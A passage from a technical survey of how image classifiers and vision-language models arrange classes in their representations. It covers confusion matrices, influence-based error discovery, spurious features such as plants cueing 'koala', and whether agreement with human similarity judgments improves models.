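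If information is missing from the encoder's output, nothing after the encoder can restore it. The options are to retrain the encoder, add a second one such as DINOv2, or take the input from an earlier point where the information still exists. For What'sUp, passing on the patches was enough. It is hard to show that information is missing, though, because a probe or a language model may fail on a vector that contains the answer. The case for retraining an encoder is stronger if several different probes fail on the same layer, and stronger still if those probes succeed on another model.

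When the information that distinguishes two things is faint, the comparison should weight the directions of the representation differently. For the cats and dogs, Herzog and Wang propose projecting the pictures onto the directions along which class names vary most, and measuring cosines only within that projection. The linear map that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to human judgments also changes the weights. It helped DINOv2 and SigLIP much more than the ImageNet classifiers, in which the information about broad categories was probably missing or could not be recovered by a linear map.

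When the next stage fails to use information in the encoder's output, the fault can be fixed without changing the encoder. LABCLIP, a question in the prompt and a different way of choosing words all do this, and they take much less work than retraining. Adding a second encoder may also raise the scores, but the next stage would still fail to use information from the first.

Whether a model can tell two things apart is easier to test in an ordinary classifier than in CLIP, because the classifier's final layer has learned from labels which directions matter. If the classifier rarely labels a lizard as a fern, its representations contain the information that separates them and the final layer uses it, however high their cosine similarity. Information that the final layer doesn't use is more likely to concern distinctions that the labels never required, such as whether the lizard is on the left.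 Closeness between lizards and ferns can still cause trouble when someone reuses the representations with a plain cosine, but weighting the directions differently may be enough to prevent that.

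## Do unexpected clusters predict errors, and how is their cause tested?

The most direct way to check a suspicious pair of classes is to count how often the classifier mistakes one for the other. A confusion matrix is a table of these counts, given as the share of each class's pictures that received each label. If closeness affects which labels a classifier gives, it should confuse classes that lie close together more often. A close pair that the classifier does not confuse may still point to a spurious feature, but finding that feature takes a different kind of test.

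### Shared features and confusion

The final layer of ResNet-50 computes each class score from 2,048 features, the activations of the layer before it, and nearly all of them have some weight. Counting the features that two classes share would therefore say little. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted this layer so that each class depends on only a few features. They left the features alone and chose new weights β to minimise

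prediction error + λ [½ (1 − α) Σ β² + α Σ |β|]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the mix of its two parts. The absolute-value term pushes many weights all the way to zero because its pull stays constant as a weight shrinks, while the pull of the squared term fades. On ImageNet, using only 20 to 30 features per class reduced accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

For each pair of classes, Wong and colleagues then compared the number of shared features with how often the network mistook one class for the other, using the higher of the error rates in the two directions. Pairs that shared more features had significantly higher error rates. In one network, "pier" and "suspension bridge" shared at least five features, and the error rates were 16% in one direction and 24% in the other.

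This supports a link between overlap inside a classifier and errors, but it gives weaker support for searching for unexpected clusters. ImageNet has so many pairs of classes that even a slight correlation would be statistically significant. The count also combines related and unrelated pairs. Piers and suspension bridges look alike, so a person could have predicted the confusion without looking inside the network. If most of the correlation comes from such pairs, it may not hold for unrelated ones like lizards and ferns. The count also leaves out features that the final layer ignores, which cosine similarity would include.

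Wong and colleagues also tested whether single features cause errors. For each misclassified picture, they found the feature that most favoured the wrong class over the right one and set it to zero. This corrected 5,673 errors, about 26% of the total. People who saw some of these pictures without labels said that an image of the zeroed feature matched the picture 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. The features therefore mostly responded to something in the pictures. But in some of the errors, the scores for the two classes were probably so close that removing any strong support for the wrong class would have changed the answer.

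### Confusion at hidden layers

A confusion matrix normally describes only a network's final predictions. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRAPHIC, which also builds one for each hidden layer by training a linear probe there and recording its mistakes on held-out images. Training the probe on the true labels shows what a linear rule could separate at that layer, while training it on the network's own predictions follows more closely what the network has learned.

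GRAPHIC then treats the matrix as a graph. Each class is a node, and the arrow from class i to class j has a weight C_ij, the share of i's pictures that the probe labelled j. An algorithm groups the classes so as to maximise the modularity

Q = (1/t) Σ (C_ij − out_i × in_j / t)

where the sum runs over pairs in the same group, out_i is all the confusion leaving class i, in_j is all the confusion arriving at class j, and t is the total. A group scores well if its classes get mixed up with one another more than their overall error rates would suggest.

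Fröhlich and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The network reached 70.3% accuracy. By the end of training, the groups mostly made intuitive sense, with people in one and trees in another. Most of this network's confusion was therefore between clearly related classes, which leaves few errors for unexpected clusters to predict.

Flatfish were an exception. At the second of the network's four main stages, the probe often labelled flatfish as men but did not label men as flatfish. The researchers looked at the pictures and found many anglers holding up their catch, a flaw that others had already noticed. This could explain the one-way confusion, since the flatfish pictures contain men but the pictures of men contain no flatfish. A cosine could not have shown that the confusion was one-way, because it is the same in both directions.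 Fröhlich and colleagues did not test the explanation by cropping out the anglers, and later layers can correct a confusion at a hidden layer.

Confusion can also come from the labels. The network often mixed up "boy", "girl" and "baby", so the researchers asked 31 people to label the same pictures, and these people made similar but fewer mistakes. Many pictures were poor quality, and a toddler could reasonably get any of the three labels. Changing the distances between these classes in the network's representations would not settle which label is right.

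### Groups chosen for their errors

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, object to treating clusters as a guide to errors. They argue that nothing in a method like Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heat maps, causes it to produce clusters with low accuracy. They did not test this by experiment, but it agrees with the case of the horse classifier that relied on source tags. The objection applies less to the method's original purpose, which was to find right answers given for bad reasons.

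Their own method, InfEmbed, groups test pictures by which training pictures affected them. The influence of a training picture z′ on a test picture z is the change in the loss on z if one removed z′ and trained again. Retraining for every picture would take far too long, so researchers approximate it by

I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Wang and colleagues compress each gradient into a vector of 100 numbers, such that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence, and run k-means on these vectors.

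Looking only at the final layer shows how this differs from ordinary closeness. Leaving out H, the similarity of two pictures is

((y − p) · (y′ − p′)) × (h · h′)

where h is the representation, p the list of predicted probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The second factor measures closeness and the first compares the errors. As an invented example, suppose a network gives a lizard 30% for "lizard", 60% for "fern" and 10% for "dog", so that y − p is (0.7, −0.6, −0.1). The table shows the first factor for this lizard and three other pictures.

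| Other picture | Probabilities (lizard, fern, dog) | First factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard with the same error | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.86 |
| Lizard classified correctly | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 |
| Fern mistaken for a lizard | 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.83 |

InfEmbed would tend to separate the four pictures even if their representations were almost the same and clustering by cosine similarity put them all together. It groups lizards that fail in the same way, and it would probably place the misclassified fern far from them.

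Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, which clusters CLIP's vectors together with the correct labels and the network's predictions. They used 1,235 networks with planted faults. The table gives the share of a group's ten top-ranked examples that belonged to the planted fault, first for Domino and then for InfEmbed.

| Planted fault | Natural images | Medical images | Medical time series |
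|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Misleading correlation | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.65 |
| Wrong labels | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better than Domino in eight of the nine comparisons. This doesn't show that closeness alone is useless, because Domino uses CLIP's representations instead of the classifier's own, and both methods use information about which answers were wrong.

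A second benchmark comes closer to testing the classifier's own distances. It uses artificial pictures in which networks with planted blind spots have to detect a square. PlaneSpot reduces a network's last-layer representations to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence, and clusters the result. It found 85% of the blind spots, while InfEmbed found 91%. But 15% of the blind spots InfEmbed reported were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. Wang and colleagues call InfEmbed's result an improvement, although on these numbers either method could be preferable. The distances inside a classifier thus seem quite useful for finding errors when combined with its confidence.

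Wang and colleagues searched ResNet-18's answers on ImageNet for groups of at least 25 pictures with at most 40% accuracy, and found 25 such groups. Most of those they describe contain classes that are hard to tell apart, such as sidewinders and horned vipers, but one consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The pictures that did the most harm to this group all showed a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. Snakes and clocks are unrelated, so this group shows that an unexpected cluster can contain many errors. However, the search accepted only groups with many errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often unexpected clusters have them.

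### Whether people name the right fault

Finding a group of errors is of little use if the person looking at it draws the wrong conclusion. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from slice discovery, the automatic search for groups of inputs that have something in common and on which a model does badly. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs of one kind of object, such as giraffes or broccoli, and marked the photographs in which a network had failed to detect it. The groups came from one of two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors, and the students didn't know which. Each student saw 12 groups and described in words where the network does badly in each.

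To check the resulting 180 guesses, the researchers used CLIP to find more pictures that fitted each description, and confirmed by hand that the pictures did fit. They counted a guess as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures for 136 guesses, of which 70 (51%) were correct.

| Source of the groups | Correct guesses | Pictures in the group that fit the guess (of 20) |
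|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

For the share of guesses that were correct, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Both algorithms differed significantly from random errors in the number of pictures that fitted the guess. Guesses that fitted more pictures were barely more likely to be correct, with a correlation of only 0.06 for the two algorithms. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of guesses were correct, compared with 61% for these algorithms overall.

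This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network misses 10% of all giraffes and also 10% of the giraffes behind fences. From 200 pictures of giraffes behind fences, an algorithm can collect the 20 that the network missed. Everyone who sees this group will blame the fence, though the network does just as well with fences as without.

Three students looked at each group, and they also disagreed about what they saw. For groups from the two algorithms, all three gave the same description in only 25% of cases, and all three descriptions differed in 30%. The check may make some real weaknesses look smaller, because CLIP may tend to find typical, easy pictures. But someone who sees lizards among plants and blames the greenery has even less evidence than these students, who knew which pictures the network got wrong.

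### Rival explanations for lizards among plants

Greenery is only one possible reason for the lizard's position. The table lists others, with an observation that would support each.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Colour or texture of the animal | Lizards cut out and placed on a plain background stay close to plants, and brown lizards are further away than green ones |
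| Background | Lizards photographed on sand are much further from plants than lizards on leaves |
| Wrong labels | The closest "lizard" pictures turn out to show only plants, and removing them moves the class mean |
| One label for unrelated things | The pictures under that label form separate clusters |
| Too few examples | Adding lizard pictures increases the distance, and other rare classes are also misplaced |
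| Choice of measure or layer | The pair is no longer unusually close under another measure |
| Chance in training | The pair is not close in other networks trained on the same data |

Several of these causes can operate together, and some have similar effects. For example, a green lizard is more likely to be sitting on a leaf, so comparing ordinary photographs can't fully separate the effect of the animal's colour from that of its background.

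Classes often overlap because they share a colour or shape. Wong and colleagues showed people pictures from pairs of classes that relied on the same feature, such as marimbas and ice lollies, and asked what the pictures had in common. People most often answered colour or shape. They were also asked whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings, which can differ between the two classes. For example, the lizard may be green in one picture, while in another the green is in the leaf behind a bird.

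Wrong labels sometimes show up as a tight group of apparent errors. InfEmbed found 139 news stories on which a language model had an accuracy of 3%. Nearly all had the label "science and technology", but the model classified them as "business". They included reports on computer firms' profits, so the model's answer was arguably as good as the label.

Putting unrelated things under one label has a less obvious effect. The network might bring their representations together, since it has to give them the same answer. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on 13 broad categories, each made up of four ImageNet classes, without telling them the original classes. One version used natural categories, and the other grouped the classes at random, so that one label covered unrelated things. They then clustered the representations within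 each category and measured how well the clusters matched the original classes.

The match was much better for the random categories in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the difference tended to be largest near the end of the network. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when classes have little in common visually, the simplest solution is for the network to learn separate features for each and combine them only in the final answer. A label that covered both lizards and ferns would therefore probably produce two clusters, so a single mixed cluster is weak evidence for a merged label. But Nguyen and Kornblith looked only within each category and did not measure whether the separate clusters under one label were closer to each other than to other clusters.

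The same experiments show why it is worth training more than one network. Two VGG-16 networks that differed only in their random starting points recovered the original classes about equally well, but at most layers they grouped the pictures quite differently. The groupings matched much better in the last few layers of the networks trained on random categories. After one pass through the data, the ResNet-50 in GRAPHIC gave the labels "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum" far too often. Changing the order of the training pictures changed which labels it overused, even with the same starting weights.

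### Changing the picture

An intervention can separate causes that go together in ordinary photographs. To test the background, a researcher could:

1. Cut the lizards out of their pictures and paste them onto sand, brick and other backgrounds without plants.
2. Paste the same lizards onto new leafy backgrounds, as a control for the effect of cutting and pasting.
3. Compute the cosine with ferns and the probability of each label for both sets.

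If the cosine similarity falls much more when the lizards are shown on sand than on new leaves, the background contributed to the closeness. If the probability of "lizard" hardly changes, the background affected the distances but barely affected the answers. Neither result shows where the network learned to represent backgrounds this way. If the cosine similarity stays high, the animal's colour or texture is the more likely cause, and the next test would be to recolour the lizards.

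Fröhlich and colleagues ran a small test of this kind after their graph showed that ResNet-50 often mistook maples for oaks. The maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks are mostly green. The researchers recoloured five pictures of each. The network then correctly labelled one maple that it had previously called an oak, and the probability of "oak" fell consistently for the recoloured oaks. An unnatural colour might lower the probability of the right class for any tree, but that would less easily explain why a maple became recognisable. The test shows that leaf colour can affect the network's answer, but ten pictures are too few to show how much of the confusion it accounts for.

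Researchers can also add a suspected cue to pictures of something else. Wong and colleagues pasted water into pictures from other classes and got the label "snorkel", and pasting in a chain-link fence produced "ballplayer". This worked consistently for the network with the refitted final layer but only in some cases for the original network. A cue found in a simplified network therefore needs a separate test in the network people use.

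### Showing the cue without the object

Pasted pictures look artificial, and the pasting itself may change a network's output. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) instead looked for real photographs that show a suspected cue but not the object. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to produce the label.

To find candidates, they split the score of each class into parts. For class k, they multiplied each feature by its weight for the class, then used PCA to find the directions along which these products vary most among the class's training pictures. The score becomes

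f_k(x) = constant + Σ α_l(x)

where α_l(x) is the amount that direction l adds for picture x. A person then looked at ten directions per class, which took about 45 seconds, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. For each direction, the person saw the training pictures with the highest α and an artificial picture that the method had generated to raise it. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

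The researchers sorted nine million photographs by α and looked for examples without the object. Four networks classified pictures of plants as "koala", bird feeders as "hummingbird" and graffiti as "freight car". Some of the networks also classified pictures of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. Only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures clearly show a feeder, so a cue can become harmful without appearing in most of a class's training pictures.

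Of these cases, the koala is the most similar to the lizard. The classifier associates plants with the koala class, probably because koalas usually sit in trees. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal this, because every test picture labelled koala contains one. Unexpected closeness could therefore point to errors that a confusion matrix misses, though Neuhaus and colleagues did not measure whether koalas and plants lie close together.

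They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and measured how well a network separates them from real test pictures of the class. A score of 1 means the network gives every real koala a higher probability of "koala" than every plant picture. ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, scored 0.803, so the picture of the plant or other cue received the higher probability in about a fifth of the comparisons. A picture entered the collection only if at least two of four networks got it wrong, so this fraction is not the error rate on ordinary photographs.

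A positive result shows that the cue is enough to produce the label, but not that the network ignores the animal. A hummingbird classifier may recognise both hummingbirds and feeders. After a negative result, the cue may still matter in combination with something else. A picture of only leaves might never be labelled "lizard", but leaves could still lead the network to choose that label when a lizard is blurred.

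### Removing a direction

After linking a direction to a cue, researchers can remove its contribution and see what changes. Neuhaus and colleagues propose a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts max(α_l, 0) from the class score for every spurious direction l. The cue can then no longer raise the score, and the repair requires no retraining or newly labeled pictures. To apply SpuFix to another network, they find the direction in its features that varies most closely with α across the class's training pictures.

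| Network | Score before | Score after | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1%, 87.1% |
| ViT-L, first trained as part of CLIP | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2%, 88.2% |

The large improvement in the first row comes partly from the choice of test photographs. The researchers chose them from those with the highest α in that network, and SpuFix removes that same α. The other three networks are a fairer test, and they improved much less. Either the matched directions capture only part of what these networks use, or the cue also affects the score in other ways.

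SpuFix changes only the class scores, so even if it stopped a classifier from calling plants "koala", the koalas would lie as close to the plants in the representations as before. Testing whether a direction causes this closeness requires removing the direction from the representations and recomputing the cosines. Removing any direction along which two classes agree tends to lower their cosine, so the result means little without a comparison with other directions of similar size. Even then, it shows only that the direction contributes to the closeness. Tests with pictures are needed to find out whether the direction stands for leaves, green or both.

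### Retraining on balanced data

None of these tests shows why the network learned the cue. If the suspected cause is that lizards in the training data usually appear among leaves, a researcher can collect or create lizard pictures with the same mix of backgrounds as the other animals, then train several networks on this balanced data and several on the original data. The researcher keeps the number of pictures the same, because extra pictures would also help if the real problem was too few examples. If lizards lie near plants in all the networks trained on the original data and in none of those trained on the balanced data, the backgrounds in the training data caused the closeness.

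Fröhlich and colleagues recommend adding pictures of maples and oaks from all seasons but did not retrain a network on them. Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of hands from one age group, then tested the network on X-rays without the mark. For each of the three marks, InfEmbed found a group of errors from that age group, and about 80% of the training pictures that most harmed the network's predictions for that group carried the mark. Such an experiment shows that a cue in the data can produce this kind of error and that InfEmbed can trace it, but not that the same thing happened in a network whose training data nobody altered.

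A related comparison uses training data with more labels. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, has classes for eucalyptus and bird feeders, so training on it rewards a network for separating them from koalas and hummingbirds. Training a ViT-B on it first raised the score on Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs from 0.850 to 0.917. The new classes may not account for all of the improvement, because ImageNet-21k also has many more pictures. Some cues, such as flags for "flagpole", still misled the network badly.

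Retraining can also overcorrect. Wong and colleagues examined two versions of BERT that detect toxic comments. The first treated words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. Other researchers had trained the second to avoid this, but it treated the same words as signs that a comment was harmless. When the second version was given a refitted final layer, adding "christianity" to comments it had correctly labeled toxic changed its label to "not toxic" 74.4% of the time. With the standard final layer, it labeled the same altered comments "not toxic" 62.2% of the time. A lizard classifier retrained on too many pictures of lizards on sand could similarly come to treat leaves as evidence against a lizard. Its representations of lizards would then lie far from those of ferns, even though it still depended on the background.

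## Which standard of relatedness should count, and does meeting it help?

These tests start from a pair of classes that someone has called unrelated, but the same pair might count as related by another standard. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins gives the example of a coffee mug, which most people would say is like a glass of water and unlike a computer. Someone packing a moving box, however, goes by shape and size and puts the mug wherever it fits. The same person later puts it in a cupboard with the other drinkware.

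### Four standards, four lists of suspicious pairs

Suppose a network places lizards close to ferns, snakes close to garden hoses, and ferns close to garden hoses. The table ranks these three pairs, along with lizards and snakes, from most related (1) to least related (4) under each of four standards. The WordNet ranks follow from its categories, since lizards and snakes are both reptiles, lizards and ferns are both organisms, and a hose shares only a very broad category with any of the others. The other ranks are invented. Under each standard, a researcher flags any of the network's three close pairs ranked third or fourth.

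| Pair | WordNet | Odd-one-out choices | Looks | Use in a garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–snake | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| lizard–fern | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| snake–hose | 3 (tied) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| fern–hose | 3 (tied) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Flagged** | snake–hose, fern–hose | lizard–fern, snake–hose | lizard–fern, fern–hose | snake–hose |

The four standards give four different lists, and each of the three pairs passes at least one standard. A pair that passes can still be harmful, as with the vine snakes and analogue clocks that Wang and colleagues found together. They do look alike, but the network still got most of that group wrong. A researcher could also shuffle the standard and count how many pairs the shuffled version flags, much as nonsense categories served as a baseline for claims about language models.

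Distances in real models can also disagree with WordNet. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) measured Euclidean distances in CLIP's text space and found "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) and "pig" (0.466) than to "service dog" (0.533) and "guide dog" (0.539). By WordNet this order is wrong, because a guide dog is a dog. The distances may partly reflect the wording, since "service dog" and "guide dog" also mention a job.

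Xue and colleagues wanted to remove a concept from an image generator without damaging others, so this order mattered to them. If they removed everything at least as close to "dog" as "guide dog" is, they would also remove cats and pigs. They therefore asked a language model which phrases mean the same thing as the concept and which should be preserved. After an object was removed this way, the generator still drew it for 26% of the equivalent phrases held back from training, compared with 73% for RealEra, an earlier method that samples from a sphere around the concept in CLIP's space. Both methods preserved other concepts about equally well. The methods also differ in other ways, so the standard of relatedness may not explain the whole gap.

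### Orderly neighbourhoods in a disorderly layout

How badly classifiers arrange their classes also depends on where one looks. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, report that related ImageNet classes form coherent local groups. They worked with the rows of weights in the final layer, which they treat as class prototypes. For ten classifiers (five vision transformers and five convolutional networks), they computed the dissimilarity of every pair of classes,

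D_ij = 1 − cos(w_i, w_j)

They then rescaled each network's table to the same mean and spread, so that no network would dominate, and averaged the ten tables into a consensus matrix with values from 0 to 1. In this matrix, the 15 nearest neighbours of "hen" are mostly other birds. "Holster" lies among weapons and "coral reef" among sea creatures. The same broad groups appear in the individual networks, but the order of the neighbours varies.

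Both this result and that of Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that ImageNet classifiers score close to chance on coarse-grained triplets, can be true, although they seem to contradict each other. A class's 15 nearest neighbours are only 1.5% of the other 999 classes, so a network could get all 15 right and scatter the remaining 984 at random. Only about one in 20 random triplets would contain two such neighbours, so a test of the overall layout barely measures whether a network gets the neighbours right. Suppose a hen is at distance 1 from a partridge, while hens, lizards and holsters are all at distance 10 from one another. The hen's nearest neighbour is right, but the network has to guess the odd one out among a hen, a lizard and a holster.

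*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds a similar split in newer vision models, which generally agree less with people on coarse-grained similarity than on fine visual detail.

The two studies also measured different things. A row of weights summarises a class, whereas the representation of a single photograph also reflects its background and lighting. Averaging ten networks removes clusters that only one of them has. The lizards among plants came from a single ViT-B, so they may not appear in the consensus. The consensus can therefore help to identify clusters peculiar to one network, but not faults that all ten learned from ImageNet. Bersch and colleagues illustrate the neighbourhoods with three classes and don't count the exceptions, so their result doesn't rule out many cases of unrelated concepts lying close together.

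Orderly neighbourhoods also don't have to come from the objects themselves. Bersch and colleagues erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled in the gap. Six representative networks still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. About 25% of the wrong answers from the full set of 35 networks were among the 25 nearest neighbours of the right class, compared with 2.9% after shuffling the labels. Neighbouring classes probably share backgrounds, as sea creatures share water, so the background cues that may place lizards near plants could also help place fish near other fish.

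### Ranking the same pictures by different standards

Bersch and colleagues then pasted cut-out objects onto 260 of these backgrounds, making 953,862 pictures. For each picture, they looked up the distance between the pasted object's class and the class the background came from. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew. Between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 furthest, it dropped by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by between 9 and 19 points in each of the 35 networks. A drop of 9.9 points remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of particular backgrounds and cut-outs. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, however, accuracy tended to rise with distance. These backgrounds were more often roads, rooms and other human surroundings than natural scenes.

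The control experiments are the most useful part for choosing a standard. They kept the pictures and the networks' answers the same but changed the distances. One alternative used linear probes trained on frozen representations from DINOv1, DINOv2 or MAE to tell the ImageNet classes apart. Another ignored the class boundaries and measured how similar the pictures in two classes are in DINOv2.

| Source of the distances | Rank correlation with the consensus | Drop in accuracy, nearest to furthest |
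|---|---|---|
| Weights of ten classifiers (the consensus) | 1.00 | 14.5 points |
| Probe on MAE | 0.56 | 12.5 points |
| Probe on DINOv2 | 0.24 | 10.2 points |
| Probe on DINOv1 | 0.25 | 8.1 points |
| Most similar pictures in DINOv2 | 0.43 | none (a rise of 2.2 points) |

As object and background became less related, measured by distances from CLIP's text network, average accuracy first fell and then rose above its starting point. WordNet distances also gave a U-shaped curve, so someone who had used only WordNet would have concluded that recognition doesn't steadily get worse with distance.

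DINOv2 appears twice in the table, once using distances between its pictures and once using a probe, both based on the same frozen representations. The distances agree better with the consensus than the probe does, but only the probe reproduces the drop in accuracy. Two similarity tables can therefore correlate moderately well and still predict quite different behaviour, as the critics of representational similarity analysis would expect.

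The drop was just as clear in networks that had not contributed to the consensus, which suggests that the consensus doesn't predict errors only because it comes from classifiers like the ones tested. With one exception, the contributing networks also didn't decline noticeably more along distances from their own weights than along distances from other networks' weights (11.4 points against 11.1).

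What classifiers have learned for separating classes is the best of the tested standards for predicting which backgrounds will mislead a classifier, but it is a poor standard for deciding what a classifier should have learned. Bersch and colleagues did not test human similarity judgments, the standard that matters most to people who want to retrain networks.

### Errors in the human standard

Some of the apparent mismatch between models and people may come from the human data. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several multimodal language models to rate, from 1 to 9, the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs, and compared the answers with people's ratings. Most models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones when averaged over the 30 types of rock. The correlations for single pairs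 were modest, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

A correlation between two tables can also be low because a model uses the same features as people but weights them differently. To check this, Sanders and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of ratings into a map with eight dimensions, then rotated and stretched the models' maps to fit human ratings of features such as lightness and grain size. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.86 for grain size but only 0.32 for red or green hue. With ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue that the smaller map had left out. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, had a correlation of about 0.01 for hue.

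The last test used the maps to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 photographs. The predictions were based on the assumption that people compare a rock with remembered examples, that similarity falls exponentially with distance, and that the category with the greatest total similarity is the most likely answer. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the map from people's own similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models provide a less noisy version of human similarity.

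If so, a model that disagrees with a sparse set of human ratings isn't necessarily wrong. However, this study covers only rocks, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave their ratings as numbers in reply to a prompt, so the ratings are weak evidence about the distances inside a classifier.

How much a model agrees with people also depends on the question. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared models with human judgments of distorted pictures. Larger models agreed less with people, as did models that had seen each picture more often in training. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures) also lowered agreement, although developers use it to help models generalise. These results suggest that agreement with people doesn't always rise as models improve. But noticing a blur is very different from knowing that a lizard is an animal, so the results may not apply to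 judgments of how concepts are related.

### Whether agreement helps: the evidence up to 2024

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason why agreement with people should help a model learn from few examples. They imagine a teacher who explains a new object using triplets, such as "it is closer to a dog than to a fern". Each triplet carries one bit of information. If the learner's own distances contradict the teacher's in a share ε of triplets, the useful information per triplet is

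C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of triplets needed grows in proportion to 1/C. With ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many triplets as one who agrees perfectly, and with ε = 0.3 about 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5 the triplets are worthless. Beyond that, they become useful again, because a learner who knows that 90% of the messages are wrong can reverse them all. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst results for models that agree with people to a medium degree.

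Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgments and found this U shape. Models with high or low agreement learned new classes from a few examples better than those in between, even after correcting for ImageNet accuracy. Models with high agreement were also more robust on ImageNet-A and on drawings and sketches of familiar objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high agreement is often enough for these benefits but not necessary.

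The left side of the U, where models that agree little with people still learn well from few examples, is harder to explain than the study suggests. In the theory, low agreement helps only when a model contradicts people more than half the time. A network that has learned anything about objects seldom does that, so its success with few examples may have another cause. Because the study compares models that were already trained, whatever made some of them agree with people may also have made them robust.

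Changing a model's agreement directly avoids this problem. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, retrained several models on NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 triplets of artificial pictures. The three pictures in a triplet show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects, and people chose which of two pictures was more like the third. With Δ for how much further away the chosen picture is than the other in cosine distance, the loss is

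max(0, 0.05 + Δ)

so training stops adjusting a triplet once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05.

The models improved at counting in 35 of 36 comparisons, at dividing a picture into objects in 16 of 20, and at estimating depth in 27 of 36. All six got better at finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot. But when a linear classifier trained on the representations sorted ordinary photographs, accuracy fell in 35 of 42 comparisons. All six models got worse at recognising flowers, breeds of cats and dogs, textures and scenes. The table shows some of the results for DINOv2.

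| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting by nearest neighbours, average error | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Counting with a trained classifier, accuracy | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Finding the same garment, first result correct | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Locating a shape, accuracy | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs, accuracy | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| Scenes, accuracy | 81.9% | 77.0% |

The first two rows use versions of the same drawn scenes. Counting by nearest neighbours improved in all six models, while counting with a trained classifier got worse in five. Sundaram and colleagues point out that the two measures aren't equivalent, because accuracy treats a count that is off by one like a count that is off by seven. Another likely reason is that nearest neighbours depend directly on distances, whereas a trained classifier learns its own weights for each direction and gains little from better distances.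 That second reason can't be the whole explanation, because a trained classifier also predicted the shape's location, and those predictions improved in every model.

AligNet improved DINOv2's recognition of cat and dog breeds, while NIGHTS made it worse. Two differences may partly explain this. AligNet's test used only one labelled picture per breed, and good starting distances matter most in that setting. AligNet and NIGHTS also used different kinds of human judgments.

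Sundaram and colleagues isolated the effect of the kind of judgment by training on 13,900 triplets from each of four sources. THINGS triplets, which compare entirely different objects, made counting and garment search worse. Triplets about blur and other distortions had little effect, as did triplets built from ImageNet's labels. Only NIGHTS triplets helped, and even with them garment search got worse again after more than about 1,000 training steps. The harm from training directly on THINGS matches what Muttenthaler, who is also an author of this paper, found with his colleagues before they added an intermediate teacher model.

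### Later tests

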